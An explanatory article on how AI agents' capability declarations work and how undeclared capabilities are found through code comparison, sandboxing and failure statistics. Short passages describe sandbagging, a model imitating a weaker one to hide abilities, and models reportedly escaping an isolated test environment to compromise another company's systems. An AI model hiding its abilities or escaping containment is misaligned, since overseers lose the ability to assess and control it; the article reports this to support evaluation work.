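# Capability declarations for deployed AI agents and how to detect undeclared capabilities

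## What a capability declaration says and what would verify it

A capability declaration is a statement by the company that built or runs an AI agent of what the agent can and cannot do. It may be a paragraph in a product manual or a file for other software to read. Customers, auditors and security teams rely on it because they rarely have the time or access to find out for themselves. An undeclared capability is anything the agent can do that its declaration omits or rules out, whether or not the developer knows about it.

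### The agent and its parts

An agent starts from a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own the model only answers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe the loop that turns it into an agent: the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries the step out with some tool, the result goes back to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats. That surrounding software is the scaffold. It runs the loop, manages the text the model sees and passes on the model's calls to tools. (Usage varies: Reid and colleagues call the part that runs the loop a "harness", while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts the tools themselves as "scaffolding".)

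Tools are the programs the model can call, such as a database search or a mail client. Permissions determine which systems will accept those calls and what actions the calls can perform. A token is a word or a piece of one. The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt at a task, and so how long it can keep working. The agent is the model, scaffold, tools, permissions and token budget together.

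An accounts agent might read supplier invoices, look up the suppliers in its company's records, and draft emails for a clerk to check and send. Its developer might declare that it can do these things but cannot move money or send company data outside the company.

Changing any one part can make that declaration false. If the agent has write access to the supplier records instead of read access, it can change a supplier's bank account number. The next payment run then sends the money to the wrong account, although the agent never accessed the bank. If the agent also has a web browser, it can paste an invoice into a form on any outside site.

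Starace (2026) measured the effect of scaffolds in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, running five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file reading. For Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy on the middle of the benchmark's three difficulty levels differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software defect; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The weakest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap. This hardly matters for a declaration, since the tools are also part of the agent.

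The token budget has a similar effect. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave models budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Scores kept rising on several benchmarks, including cybersecurity and expert-level mathematics, but rose much less on some others. Newer models usually scored higher at the large budgets, so replacing the model also affects capability, and a test on a small budget can miss much of the difference.

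A declaration for a deployed agent describes the deployed system, so a developer cannot write it by copying what the model's maker published about the bare model. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, distinguishes studying the bare model, where a prompt or a tool result is just another input, from studying the deployed system, where a new prompt template, scaffold or tool yields a different system. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) suggests, on preliminary evidence, that a model's answers to questions may similarly be a poor guide to how an agent built on it will behave.

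### Capability, propensity and permission

A capability is what an agent can achieve under stated conditions, while a propensity is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that can assign staff to tasks well but makes poor assignments because of a bias about age or gender. In the paper's model, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with ability. As a propensity such as risk aversion increases, the chance of success rises and then falls, because reckless and timid systems both do badly.

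A single test result doesn't separate an agent's abilities from its inclinations. If the accounts agent has never made a payment, it may be unable to, or it may be able but disinclined, and a differently worded prompt can change that inclination.

Permission is what the agent may do, and companies set it through prompt instructions or access controls. An instruction such as "never make a payment" relies on the model's tendency to follow instructions, so it changes the agent's propensity to act but does not remove the capability. An access control, such as a database account that rejects every attempt to write, removes the capability for as long as the control holds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, one of the *AI Act Documents*, similarly lists capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (such as access to tools and computing power) under separate headings.

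A declaration that relies on a control is accurate only while the control holds, and controls can fail. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment. They used a previously unknown vulnerability, gained internet access and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. A declaration that those agents "cannot reach the internet" would have been right about their permissions but wrong about their capability.

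### Claims of presence and claims of absence

The accounts agent's declaration contains three claims of presence (it reads invoices, looks up suppliers and drafts emails) and two claims of absence (it cannot move money or send company data outside).

One success proves that an agent has a declared capability, at least in the sense that it can do the task at all. For example, a tester can give the agent an invoice and compare the data it extracts with the original. A buyer will also want reliability, because an agent that reads only one invoice in five is of no use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

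Reliability is a sensible standard for declaring that an agent can read invoices, but it is much too lax for declaring that an agent cannot move money. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment once in 200 attempts does not do so reliably, but the money is still lost. So "cannot" in a declaration has to mean something stricter than "does not reliably". A declaration can also easily omit abilities that work only occasionally, because nobody advertises them or thinks to deny them.

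As Reid and colleagues point out, one example is enough to show that an agent has a capability, but showing that it lacks one takes exhaustive testing, possibly against an agent with a reason to hide it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, likewise conclude that evaluations in general establish lower bounds on capability and never upper bounds.

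Their best example comes from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. When the Naptime project team put the same model in a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when given several. A developer who declared the model nearly incapable of such exploits after the first test would have done so in good faith.

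Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what better elicitation would reach. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no principled method for telling when elicitation is complete. The size of the remaining gap is therefore unknown, which complicates any claim that a model lacks a capability.

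Mahran proves a stronger limit, which more elicitation does not remove. If a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, and knows how the evaluator perceives them, it can reply as though it drew fewer distinctions than it does. An exact imitation of a weaker model leaves no trace in its behaviour, so the evaluator can treat a failed test as proof of inability only if it assumes that the model is cooperating. The theorem is about the distinctions a model can draw, which are necessary for success at a task but not sufficient. It also assumes that the model can compute the imitation, and a real model might make mistakes.

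### What a run of failures is worth

Failures do carry information, and one can calculate how much. Suppose a tester gives the accounts agent n independent chances to get money moved, drawn at random from some set of tasks, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. A large p makes such a clean run very unlikely. The tester picks a level α below which the run would be too unlikely to believe, usually 5%, and solves (1 − p)^n = α. This gives an upper bound on the success rate, at confidence 1 − α:

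p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

For more than a few dozen trials, the bound is close to 3/n, so a limit ten times tighter requires ten times as many trials, and the bound never reaches zero. Even a rate of 0.3% may not be small in practice. If the company puts 1,000 invoices a week through the agent, and each gives it the same opportunity to divert a payment as the test tasks did, that rate means about three diverted payments a week.

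The bound is also limited because p is an average over the set of tasks that the tester drew from. If 2% of the set consists of invoices with some odd feature, and the agent always succeeds in moving money on those, a random sample of 100 tasks has about a 13% chance of missing all of them. The bound does not cover kinds of invoice that are absent from the set. Barnett and Thiergart make this point about prediction from test scores, which works for further tasks from the same set, whereas real tasks do not come from a standardised set. A fraudster writing an invoice to manipulate the agent will choose whatever wording works rather than sample at random.

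If an agent does roughly the same thing each time it repeats a task, a thousand trials made up of 50 tasks run 20 times each may provide little more information than 50 trials, for which the bound is nearly 6%. Starace ran every question three times and accounted for the repetition by resampling whole questions, with all their attempts, when estimating uncertainty.

Elicitation also limits what repeated trials can show. The p in the formula applies to one agent with one prompt, one scaffold and one token budget. A better scaffold makes a different agent with its own p, and the tester has run no trials on that agent. More runs of the original GPT-4 Turbo test would have estimated the 5% more precisely, but they would not have revealed the 71%.

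### Where undeclared capabilities come from

A declaration can miss a capability for five reasons, and the accounts agent could suffer from any of them.

- Wrong description. The developer writes that the agent has read access to the supplier records, and the database account it uses also accepts changes. Perhaps someone copied the sentence from an older version. No test of the model would reveal the mistake, but a look at the account's settings would.
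- Weak elicitation. Testers ask the agent to get an invoice paid, using a short prompt and a small token budget. It fails and they record an inability. A user with more patience, or a better scaffold, later succeeds.
- Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. The model performs below its real ability on the test, through a strategy of its own or because someone trained it to. The tester sees a failed trial, exactly as with weak elicitation, and a better prompt may not help.
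- Tool combination. The supplier look-up passes its search text to an outside company register. The invoice reader opens confidential documents. Neither tool has the job of sending data out, yet an agent with both can copy a line from a confidential invoice into the search box, and the line leaves the company.
- Later change. The developer installs a newer model, or an administrator widens a permission, and nobody revises the declaration. The change need not be anyone's decision: Reid and colleagues warn that the tools and channels within an agent's reach can grow while it is running, beyond what anyone reviewed when they designed it.

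## What deployed agents declare today

Developers publish capability declarations for their agents, mostly so that other software can find an agent and send it work. The two most important protocols here are the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to its tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that 20 supported MCP and six, all business platforms, supported A2A.

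### The A2A Agent Card

An Agent Card is a small file that an agent's operator publishes for other agents to read. It is in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference page, which predates version 1.0 of the protocol, lists the fields. A card for the accounts agent might look like this, without some optional fields:

```json
{
  "protocolVersion": "0.3.0",
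  "name": "Accounts Agent",
  "description": "Handles supplier invoices for an accounts team.",
  "url": "(address of the agent)",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "provider": { "organization": "Example Software Ltd" },
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "login": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "security": [ { "schemes": { "login": { "list": [] } } } ],
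  "defaultInputModes": [ "application/pdf", "text/plain" ],
  "defaultOutputModes": [ "text/plain" ],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "read-invoice",
      "name": "Read an invoice",
      "description": "Extracts the supplier, amount and due date.",
      "tags": [ "invoices" ],
      "examples": [ "How much do we owe on this invoice?" ]
    },
    {
      "id": "find-supplier",
      "name": "Look up a supplier",
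      "description": "Finds a supplier in the company's records.",
      "tags": [ "suppliers" ]
    },
    {
      "id": "draft-email",
      "name": "Draft an email",
      "description": "Writes an email for a clerk to check and send.",
      "tags": [ "email" ]
    }
  ],
  "signatures": [ { "protected": "(header)", "signature": "(signature)" } ]
}
```

The skills on the card declare what the agent can do. Google Cloud's page defines a skill as something the agent is "highly likely to succeed at", so listing one claims that the agent can do it reliably, though the definition doesn't set a success rate. That standard suits a caller looking for help with invoices. But if the agent manages to change a supplier's bank account number one time in fifty, under this definition the developer is right to leave that off the card.

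Some of the other fields are easy to misread as limits on what the agent can do. `capabilities` covers features of the A2A protocol, such as whether the agent can stream its replies. The output modes are the file types of its replies, so an agent that lists only plain text may still edit a database. `security` lists the credentials a caller must present to use the agent, not the systems the agent itself can log in to.

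The card has no fields where ordinary software could look up the two claims of absence. The developer could add "cannot move money" to the description, where a person or a language model might notice it. The card also has no fields for the agent's model, scaffold, tools, permissions or token budget. The developer can replace any of these without changing anything on the card except the version number, which the developer also chooses.

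An operator may also keep a second, extended card for callers who have logged in. An auditor who reads only the public card could mistake a skill listed only on the extended card for an undeclared one.

### What a signature proves

The signature at the end of the card is optional. The developer computes it from the card's contents with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text and that nobody has altered it since. (The reader still has to know whose key it is.)

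The signature on the card doesn't prove that the text is true. If the developer is wrong about what the supplier look-up can do, the signature is still valid. But the developer can't easily disown the statement afterwards, and that may make developers more careful about what they sign.

The signature covers only the card, so it remains valid even if the developer later installs a different model. Some proposals, covered in the section on checking the running agent, therefore tie a certificate to a manifest, a machine-readable list of the agent's components.

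### Tool descriptions in MCP

In MCP, the agent's scaffold connects to a program called a server, which offers tools. *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)* (Van Bussel, 2026) describes the opening handshake, which establishes which protocol features both sides support. The scaffold can then request a list of the server's tools. Each tool comes with a name, a plain-language description and a schema specifying its inputs.

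The scaffold passes these descriptions to the model, which uses them to decide when to call a tool and with what input. A tool description is therefore partly an instruction to the model, and its author has much more reason to explain how to use the tool than to list its side effects. "Find a supplier by name" would work well as a description of the accounts agent's look-up tool, but it omits that the tool sends the search text to an outside company register.

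Since 2025, a server has also been able to attach optional hints to a tool, such as a read-only hint, which means that the tool does not modify data. Software can look up these hints, but the tool's author sets them, so they are only as reliable as that author. The next section covers how often tools' descriptions disagree with their code.

For an auditor, the full list of an agent's MCP tools is more informative than its Agent Card, because it includes tools that nobody thought worth advertising. An outside caller with only the card doesn't see that list. Currently, even getting one server's description requires connecting to the server. Van Bussel reports that MCP's March 2026 roadmap included "Server Cards", which would put that description at a public address for registries and other software to read.

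### Proposals for richer declarations

OpenID Connect is the protocol behind many "log in with" buttons. An identity provider issues a signed token containing statements about the user, called claims. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes similar tokens for agents. Despite the version number, it is one author's proposal. The required claims identify the agent's type, model, provider and running instance. This is more than an Agent Card contains, and it lets a service that receives the token notice that the model has changed.

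The proposal also recommends a claim for capabilities, which is an array of short identifiers, and one for attestation, which is evidence about a running system that another party can check without trusting the operator. The receiving service verifies the signature on this evidence, compares measurements of the platform with known good values, and checks a one-time number and a timestamp to rule out old evidence. If these checks pass, the service has good evidence of what software it is dealing with, but only the provider's word that the list of capabilities is complete.

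Two other formats are proposals in Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft is valid for at most six months, and submission gives it no official standing.

*AgentCard* (Tsoi, 2026) proposes a card format separate from A2A's Agent Card. A card needs an identifier, a name, a version, an address and at least one capability, which may come with schemas for its inputs and outputs. The developer can also state how much energy the agent uses per call. Validators must reject any non-zero figure below about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the physical minimum for erasing one bit of information at roughly room temperature, but they have no rule for detecting a false capability. Tsoi acknowledges this and tells readers not to grant privileges based on declared capabilities or the card's "trust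 tier", which the agent's operator also fills in. The draft's expiry date was 25 October 2026.

Tsoi is concerned about agents that advertise abilities they lack. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern and cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could exploit A2A's Agent Cards to attract an outsized share of tasks. Overclaiming is a natural concern where agents compete for work, and a buyer can often discover it by giving the agent a job. An undeclared capability is the opposite problem, and ordinary use may never reveal it. A company could use the accounts agent successfully for years without learning that it could change bank details.

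Van Bussel's draft is the only one of these proposals that lets a developer state explicitly that an agent lacks a capability. In a profile under his model, each capability has one of four support levels: `native`, `emulated`, `partial` or `none`. Van Bussel includes `none` so that a reader can tell a capability that the agent is known to lack from one that nobody has assessed. This improves on the Agent Card, where a missing capability could mean either. For example, the accounts agent's developer could enter an identifier such as `payments.send` with the level `none`.

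The profile also has a field for network access, with the values `none`, `allowlist` and `full`. The correct value for the accounts agent would be `allowlist`, because its supplier look-up has to contact the outside register. Confidential text could get out through that same register, so the value might reassure a reader more than it should.

A profile can link to an attestation with an issuer, method, date and expiry date. The link applies to the profile as a whole, so it doesn't show which capabilities the issuer examined. Each `none` can have free-text notes, but there is no field for how many attempts the testers made or for the prompt, scaffold and token budget they used. A profile's trust level can be "verified" based on self-certification alone, and a developer can claim the highest level, "enterprise", with no evidence. Van Bussel calls the approach "Claims, not contracts" and leaves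 verification to whoever relies on the profile.

### Declarations with test results attached

Xu and colleagues go further and have someone other than the developer test the agent. The agent has an identifier recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. It sends a signed list of claims about itself to an issuer, which checks them in several steps:

1. The issuer confirms who controls the agent.
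2. To check the model, it sends a fresh prompt and looks in the answer for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model's maker has built into its output.
3. It sends test queries to each tool that the agent declares.
4. It runs benchmarks suited to the agent's declared field and signs the scores into a credential, with a link to the full report.

In the paper's example credential, an agent scores 0.785 out of 1 on the AgentBench benchmark, with separate scores such as 0.82 for planning and 0.68 for operating-system tasks. If the issuer is honest, as the paper assumes, a buyer learns that the agent reached these scores on that version of the benchmark. That is much better evidence that the agent has a capability than the developer's word.

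The issuer's checks do little to support a claim that an agent lacks a capability. The issuer queries only the tools on the agent's list, so it would miss an unlisted payment tool. The benchmarks match the agent's declared field, so nobody tests whether the invoice agent can be made to move money. Even a very low score would only be a lower bound on what the agent can do, for the reasons given in the previous section.

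AgentDID also includes a check just before two agents work together. One asks the other to summarise a text, fetch the date with one tool and compute a checksum with another, within a time limit. Passing shows that the agent is running and that those tools work at that moment, but an agent with an extra, undeclared tool would also pass. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the underlying cryptography is sound, an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting an honest verifier to accept a false identity or a false state. The theorem covers false states such as an agent claiming to be ready for a task when it isn't, but it doesn't cover concealed abilities.

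Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, complain that capability claims across the industry are self-declared, and want them based on what an agent can demonstrably do under set conditions. (All three list an affiliation with Tesseris, the organisation whose name the system echoes.) In their design, a verification process evaluates an agent's claimed capabilities and security properties. Ordinary servers store the full records, and a blockchain stores short digital fingerprints of them. Anyone can recompute a fingerprint and compare it with the one on the blockchain to check whether a record has been altered, but this doesn't show whether the original test was careful.

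An issuer could sign failures as well as successes. Suppose a credential recorded that the accounts agent failed in all 1,000 independent attempts to get money moved, and named the model, scaffold, tools, token budget and set of tasks. A reader could then calculate the bound from the previous section, a success rate of at most 0.3% on tasks of that kind. This would be a modest claim that the capability is absent, but another tester could try to refute it. AgentDID's example credential includes the benchmark's version and a fingerprint of its dataset, but it has no field for the scaffold or the token budget.

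| Format | Status | Field for the model | Place for a claim of absence | Evidence attached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2A Agent Card | In use | No | Free text | None |
| MCP tool description | In use | No | Free text, read-only hint | None |
| Nagabhushanaradhya's OIDC-A | Proposal | Required | None | Attestation of the running system |
| Tsoi's AgentCard | Proposal | No | Free text | None |
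| Van Bussel's ACPM | Proposal | Optional | Support level `none` | Optional link to an attestation |
| Xu and colleagues' AgentDID | Research prototype | Yes | None | Signed benchmark scores |

### System cards and the AI Agent Index

Developers can use prose to declare what these formats leave out, mainly in system cards, which are reports that describe a model or agent and the tests it has been through. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers topics including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations, cyber capabilities, autonomy, and risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a system card, developers can explain how they tested the agent, how often it failed and how far they trust the results. But ordinary software can't easily compare one system card with another, or with the agent the software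 is dealing with.

A more basic problem is that most system cards describe models rather than agents. Staufer and colleagues measured how much developers publish about the agents themselves. They began with 95 candidates and kept those that could work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act on their surroundings and handle varied tasks. Agents also had to be publicly available and have many users or a major developer. Thirty qualified by the cutoff of 31 December 2025. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information, without running their own tests, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

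Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, giving 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). The share without information was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

Only four of the 30 agents had a system card that covered the agent itself rather than just its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (The paper gives four in its main findings but only two in its case study of ChatGPT Agent.) Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers had published capability benchmark scores for nine, often without corresponding safety results.

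Published statements about agents can contain little information. An outside firm tested the security of HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results. HubSpot can't foresee every agent its customers will build, and those customers can't inspect the model, so it isn't clear which of them could write an accurate declaration.

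An empty field in the index means the researchers found no public information. The company may have run tests without publishing the results, and some companies will have published more in the year since. The index also excludes agents built for a single line of work, such as the accounts agent. The figures cover some of the most prominent products on the market, and I would be surprised if smaller developers published more.

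### NIST's work on agent standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an early stage of work in this area. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The initiative aims to support industry-led standards, foster open-source protocols for agents, and fund and conduct research on agent security and identity. In the announcement, NIST promised guidelines and other deliverables in the following months. The initiative's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes the guidelines as voluntary.

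The more concrete work concerns identity. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask which metadata an agent's identity needs and whether that metadata should stay fixed or change with the task. They also ask how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. The paper is a request for advice and doesn't propose a declaration format. Its initial scope covers agents inside businesses but not external agents from untrusted sources, for which a reader would most need a checkable declaration.

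The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for Galluzzo's conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In August, NIST's blog post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, announced plans for more posts, an online resource hub and formal publications. The next post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October. In mid-November, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still inviting comments and calling the project "potential" on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence").

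## Comparing declarations with code and permissions

The easiest way to check a declaration is to read the code it describes. A reviewer would notice the unmentioned request to the outside company register by comparing the description of the accounts agent's supplier look-up with its code, without running the agent or testing its model.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, studied this kind of mismatch. They count a tool as inconsistent if its description and its code amount to different functions, or if running it affects its surroundings in a way that the description doesn't disclose. They distinguish seven types, which they illustrate with a file-search tool:

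| Type | Description | What the code does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Undeclared resource use | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
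| Undeclared change of state | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder to every user of the machine |
| Undeclared data flow | "Search local files by name" | Uploads the search text |

An overclaimed function is the opposite of an undeclared capability, because the tool does less than described. An ambiguous description may or may not hide an undeclared capability. In the other five types, the tool does something its description omits.

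### How a detector works

Nobody can read thousands of tools by hand, so Shi and colleagues built a detector, DCIChecker, for MCP servers written in Python. On the supplier look-up it would work like this:

1. Extract the description. The detector searches the source code for the places where the developer registers tools, and collects each tool's name, inputs and description. If the developer wrote no separate description, MCP's Python software uses the comment at the top of the function.
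2. Trace the code. Starting from the look-up's main function, the detector follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It drops routine library code and lists sensitive operations such as network requests, with their arguments where it can work them out. The request to the company register would be on this list.
3. Compare the two. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the description and the code twice. One prompt asks whether they are consistent and the other whether they are inconsistent. Each time the model gives its reasons and names the type of any mismatch.
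4. Confirm the mismatch. If the two answers agree, including on the type, the detector accepts them. If not, a third prompt has the model weigh both sets of reasons and decide.

Step 1 is difficult for many ordinary code scanners. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains that these scanners find a web application's entry points from its explicit routes, whereas MCP developers register tools in many different ways.

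Questioning the model twice in step 3 makes a large difference. Shi and colleagues checked 400 real tools by hand. With only the first prompt, the model missed more than half of the mismatches. With only the second, it missed none, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. The full procedure produced 8 false alarms among 200 flagged tools and missed 5 mismatches among the 200 it passed, for a precision of 96% (the share of alarms that were right) and a recall of 97% (the share of mismatches caught).

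The recall figure is inflated, though, because half of the 400 tools were ones the detector had flagged, whereas it flagged only 11% of the tools it compared in the full dataset. It missed five mismatches among the 200 tools it had passed, or 2.5%. At that rate, it probably missed around 380 among the roughly 15,100 tools it passed in all, while finding about 1,830. That would put its recall on the full dataset nearer 83%, although an estimate based on five misses is rough.

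### How often descriptions and code disagree

The full dataset contained 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, but 2,170 of the tools had no description. DCIChecker compared description with code for the other 17,030 and flagged 1,907 as inconsistent, which is 11.2% of the tools compared and 9.93% of the full dataset. At least one tool was inconsistent on 775 servers (35%), so an agent connected to five servers picked at random would have nearly a 90% chance of using at least one of those servers.

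The 9.93% covers all types of mismatch, not just undeclared capabilities. Overclaimed functions were the most common type, at 35% of the mismatches, while undeclared side effects (the last three rows of the table) made up 25%. Some individual cases are still worrying. One tool, described as echoing a message, added a secret key from the server's settings to its reply. Another was described as converting a "local" PDF file but uploaded it to an outside service. A third, according to its description, would ask for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order immediately.

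Researchers have made the same comparison for agent skills and found much higher rates of mismatch. Agent skills are folders of instructions, often with scripts for the agent to run, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. They are unrelated to the skills listed on an A2A Agent Card. For *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reviewers read the 500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace, and found a mismatch in 259 (52%). *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) scanned 49,943 skills automatically and reported at least one mismatch in 80%.

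These rates differ partly because a skill contains more behaviour than a single tool, and partly because the researchers counted different things. Wu, Li and Liu sorted behaviour into 29 types of capability, such as reading files or running commands, and compared the types each skill declares with those it implements. Under this method, a skill that reads files has an undeclared capability if its description doesn't mention this. More than half of their 250,706 mismatches were capabilities that skills had but didn't declare. Meng and colleagues compared whole behaviours instead, and only 41 of the 442 mismatches that their reviewers marked were undeclared behaviours. A figure such as "80% of skills are inconsistent" therefore depends partly on how much detail the researchers expected from a description.

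### Permissions and the "allowed-tools" field

A reviewer needs to check the permissions as well as the code, especially for general tools. For example, Shi and colleagues found a tool described as executing database queries "safely", but its code ran any command it received, including commands to change the data. If the accounts agent had a tool like this, the code would place almost no limit on it, so the agent's ability to change data would depend on whether the database account had write access.

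A skill's author can list the tools it uses in the "allowed-tools" field, which looks like a list of permissions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains why this list doesn't fully describe what the skill can do. The field pre-approves the listed tools, so users of at least one major agent no longer have to confirm each use, but every other tool stays available. The field is optional, and nothing checks it against the skill's contents. It also has no way to declare that a skill reads passwords or the machine's settings. Even an accurate list gives little information if it includes a shell (a program for running commands on the computer), because a script run through the shell can do anything that the agent's own session allows.

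Pandey and colleagues profiled 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces between late July and late August 2026. They define a skill's attack surface as the set of consequential actions that its files give it the means to perform. A language model read every file in each skill and inferred its capabilities. It found that half of the listings had the means to run shell commands, 35% to read files, 31% to write files, 31% to use the network, and 13% to access credentials such as passwords.

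Only 770 (13%) of the 6,061 listings with a readable header included a list of pre-approved tools. Pandey and colleagues compared the capabilities declared in those lists with the inferred ones, using only the five classes of capability that such a list can express. Only 166 lists matched. Of the 770, 457 (59%) left out at least one class and 304 (39%) included an unneeded one, with some doing both.

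Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions found the opposite, that developers mostly ask for more permissions than they need. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so its developer has to list every permission it needs, whereas a skill works just as well with an incomplete list or none. This explanation seems right, and it suggests that declarations would become more complete if agents blocked whatever a skill had not declared.

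The study's figures come from a commercial scanner made by Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work. No outsider has evaluated the scanner. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, its verdict on whether a skill was malicious stayed the same 84% of the time.

### Over-privilege depends on the task

A skill can also do more than the user's task requires, whatever its description contains. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an example skill that records a user's working sessions and charts them. The user asks to see the chart for the past week, but the skill's instructions also have the agent send the report to someone on the messaging service Telegram, and collect network settings and command history to send out.

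They call a sensitive action over-privileged for a given request if the request did not authorise it, or if the agent could have completed the task without it. Sending the report is therefore fine when the user has asked for that, but over-privileged when the user only wants to look at a chart. It would still be over-privileged if the skill's description were accurate, so over-privilege and undeclared capability are different faults, although one skill often has both.

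To find over-privileged actions, SkillScope maps the steps in a skill's instructions and scripts into a graph, and a language model picks out those that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose. The system then writes user requests that should lead the agent to each suspect step. It runs every request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the step removed. A model judges whether the request authorised the step and whether the second run still did what the user wanted. The second run is needed because a record of a run shows what an agent accessed but not what it needed, as *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) points out.

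Among 68,312 skills, this procedure found 8,328 with a suspect step and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. The cause was in the plain-language instructions for 5,541 of these skills and in the scripts for 1,498, with 449 in both groups. A scanner that reads only code would therefore miss most of the over-privileged skills. On 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged, SkillScope raised 6 false alarms and missed 5 cases.

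### Reading the code and running it

DCIChecker uses static analysis, which means reading the code without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the software in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records what it does. SkillScope uses both. When Wu, Wang and colleagues replaced the two runs with a model's assessment based on reading alone, errors on the same 200 skills rose to 25 false alarms and 18 misses.

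*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports a smaller comparison of both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. The static tool, which searches for telltale keywords, flagged two and missed the other seven because they are written in JavaScript, which it can't read. The sandbox flagged all nine because it watches the running program, whatever its language. But the test included no harmless servers, so it gives no false-positive rate. Five of the JavaScript servers also received the same risk score despite having quite different flaws, so the sandbox may have been reacting to something they all do at startup.

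Running the software also has a serious weakness, because one run exercises only a small part of it. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all of their listings in a sandbox. Half of the listings could use a shell, but the researchers saw a shell in use in only about one in twelve. Some skills included a setup script that permanently changes the agent's configuration, but the sandboxed agent never ran it because no instruction mentions it. It can also be hard to tell the skill's actions from those of the agent running it. For a smaller group of listings, the researchers also ran the agent without the skill, and it still used a shell every time.

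Of the 3,339 listings where either method found a risk, both methods found one in 978. Only static reading found a risk in 1,653, and only the sandbox found one in 708, so a reviewer who used just one method would have missed many of these listings.

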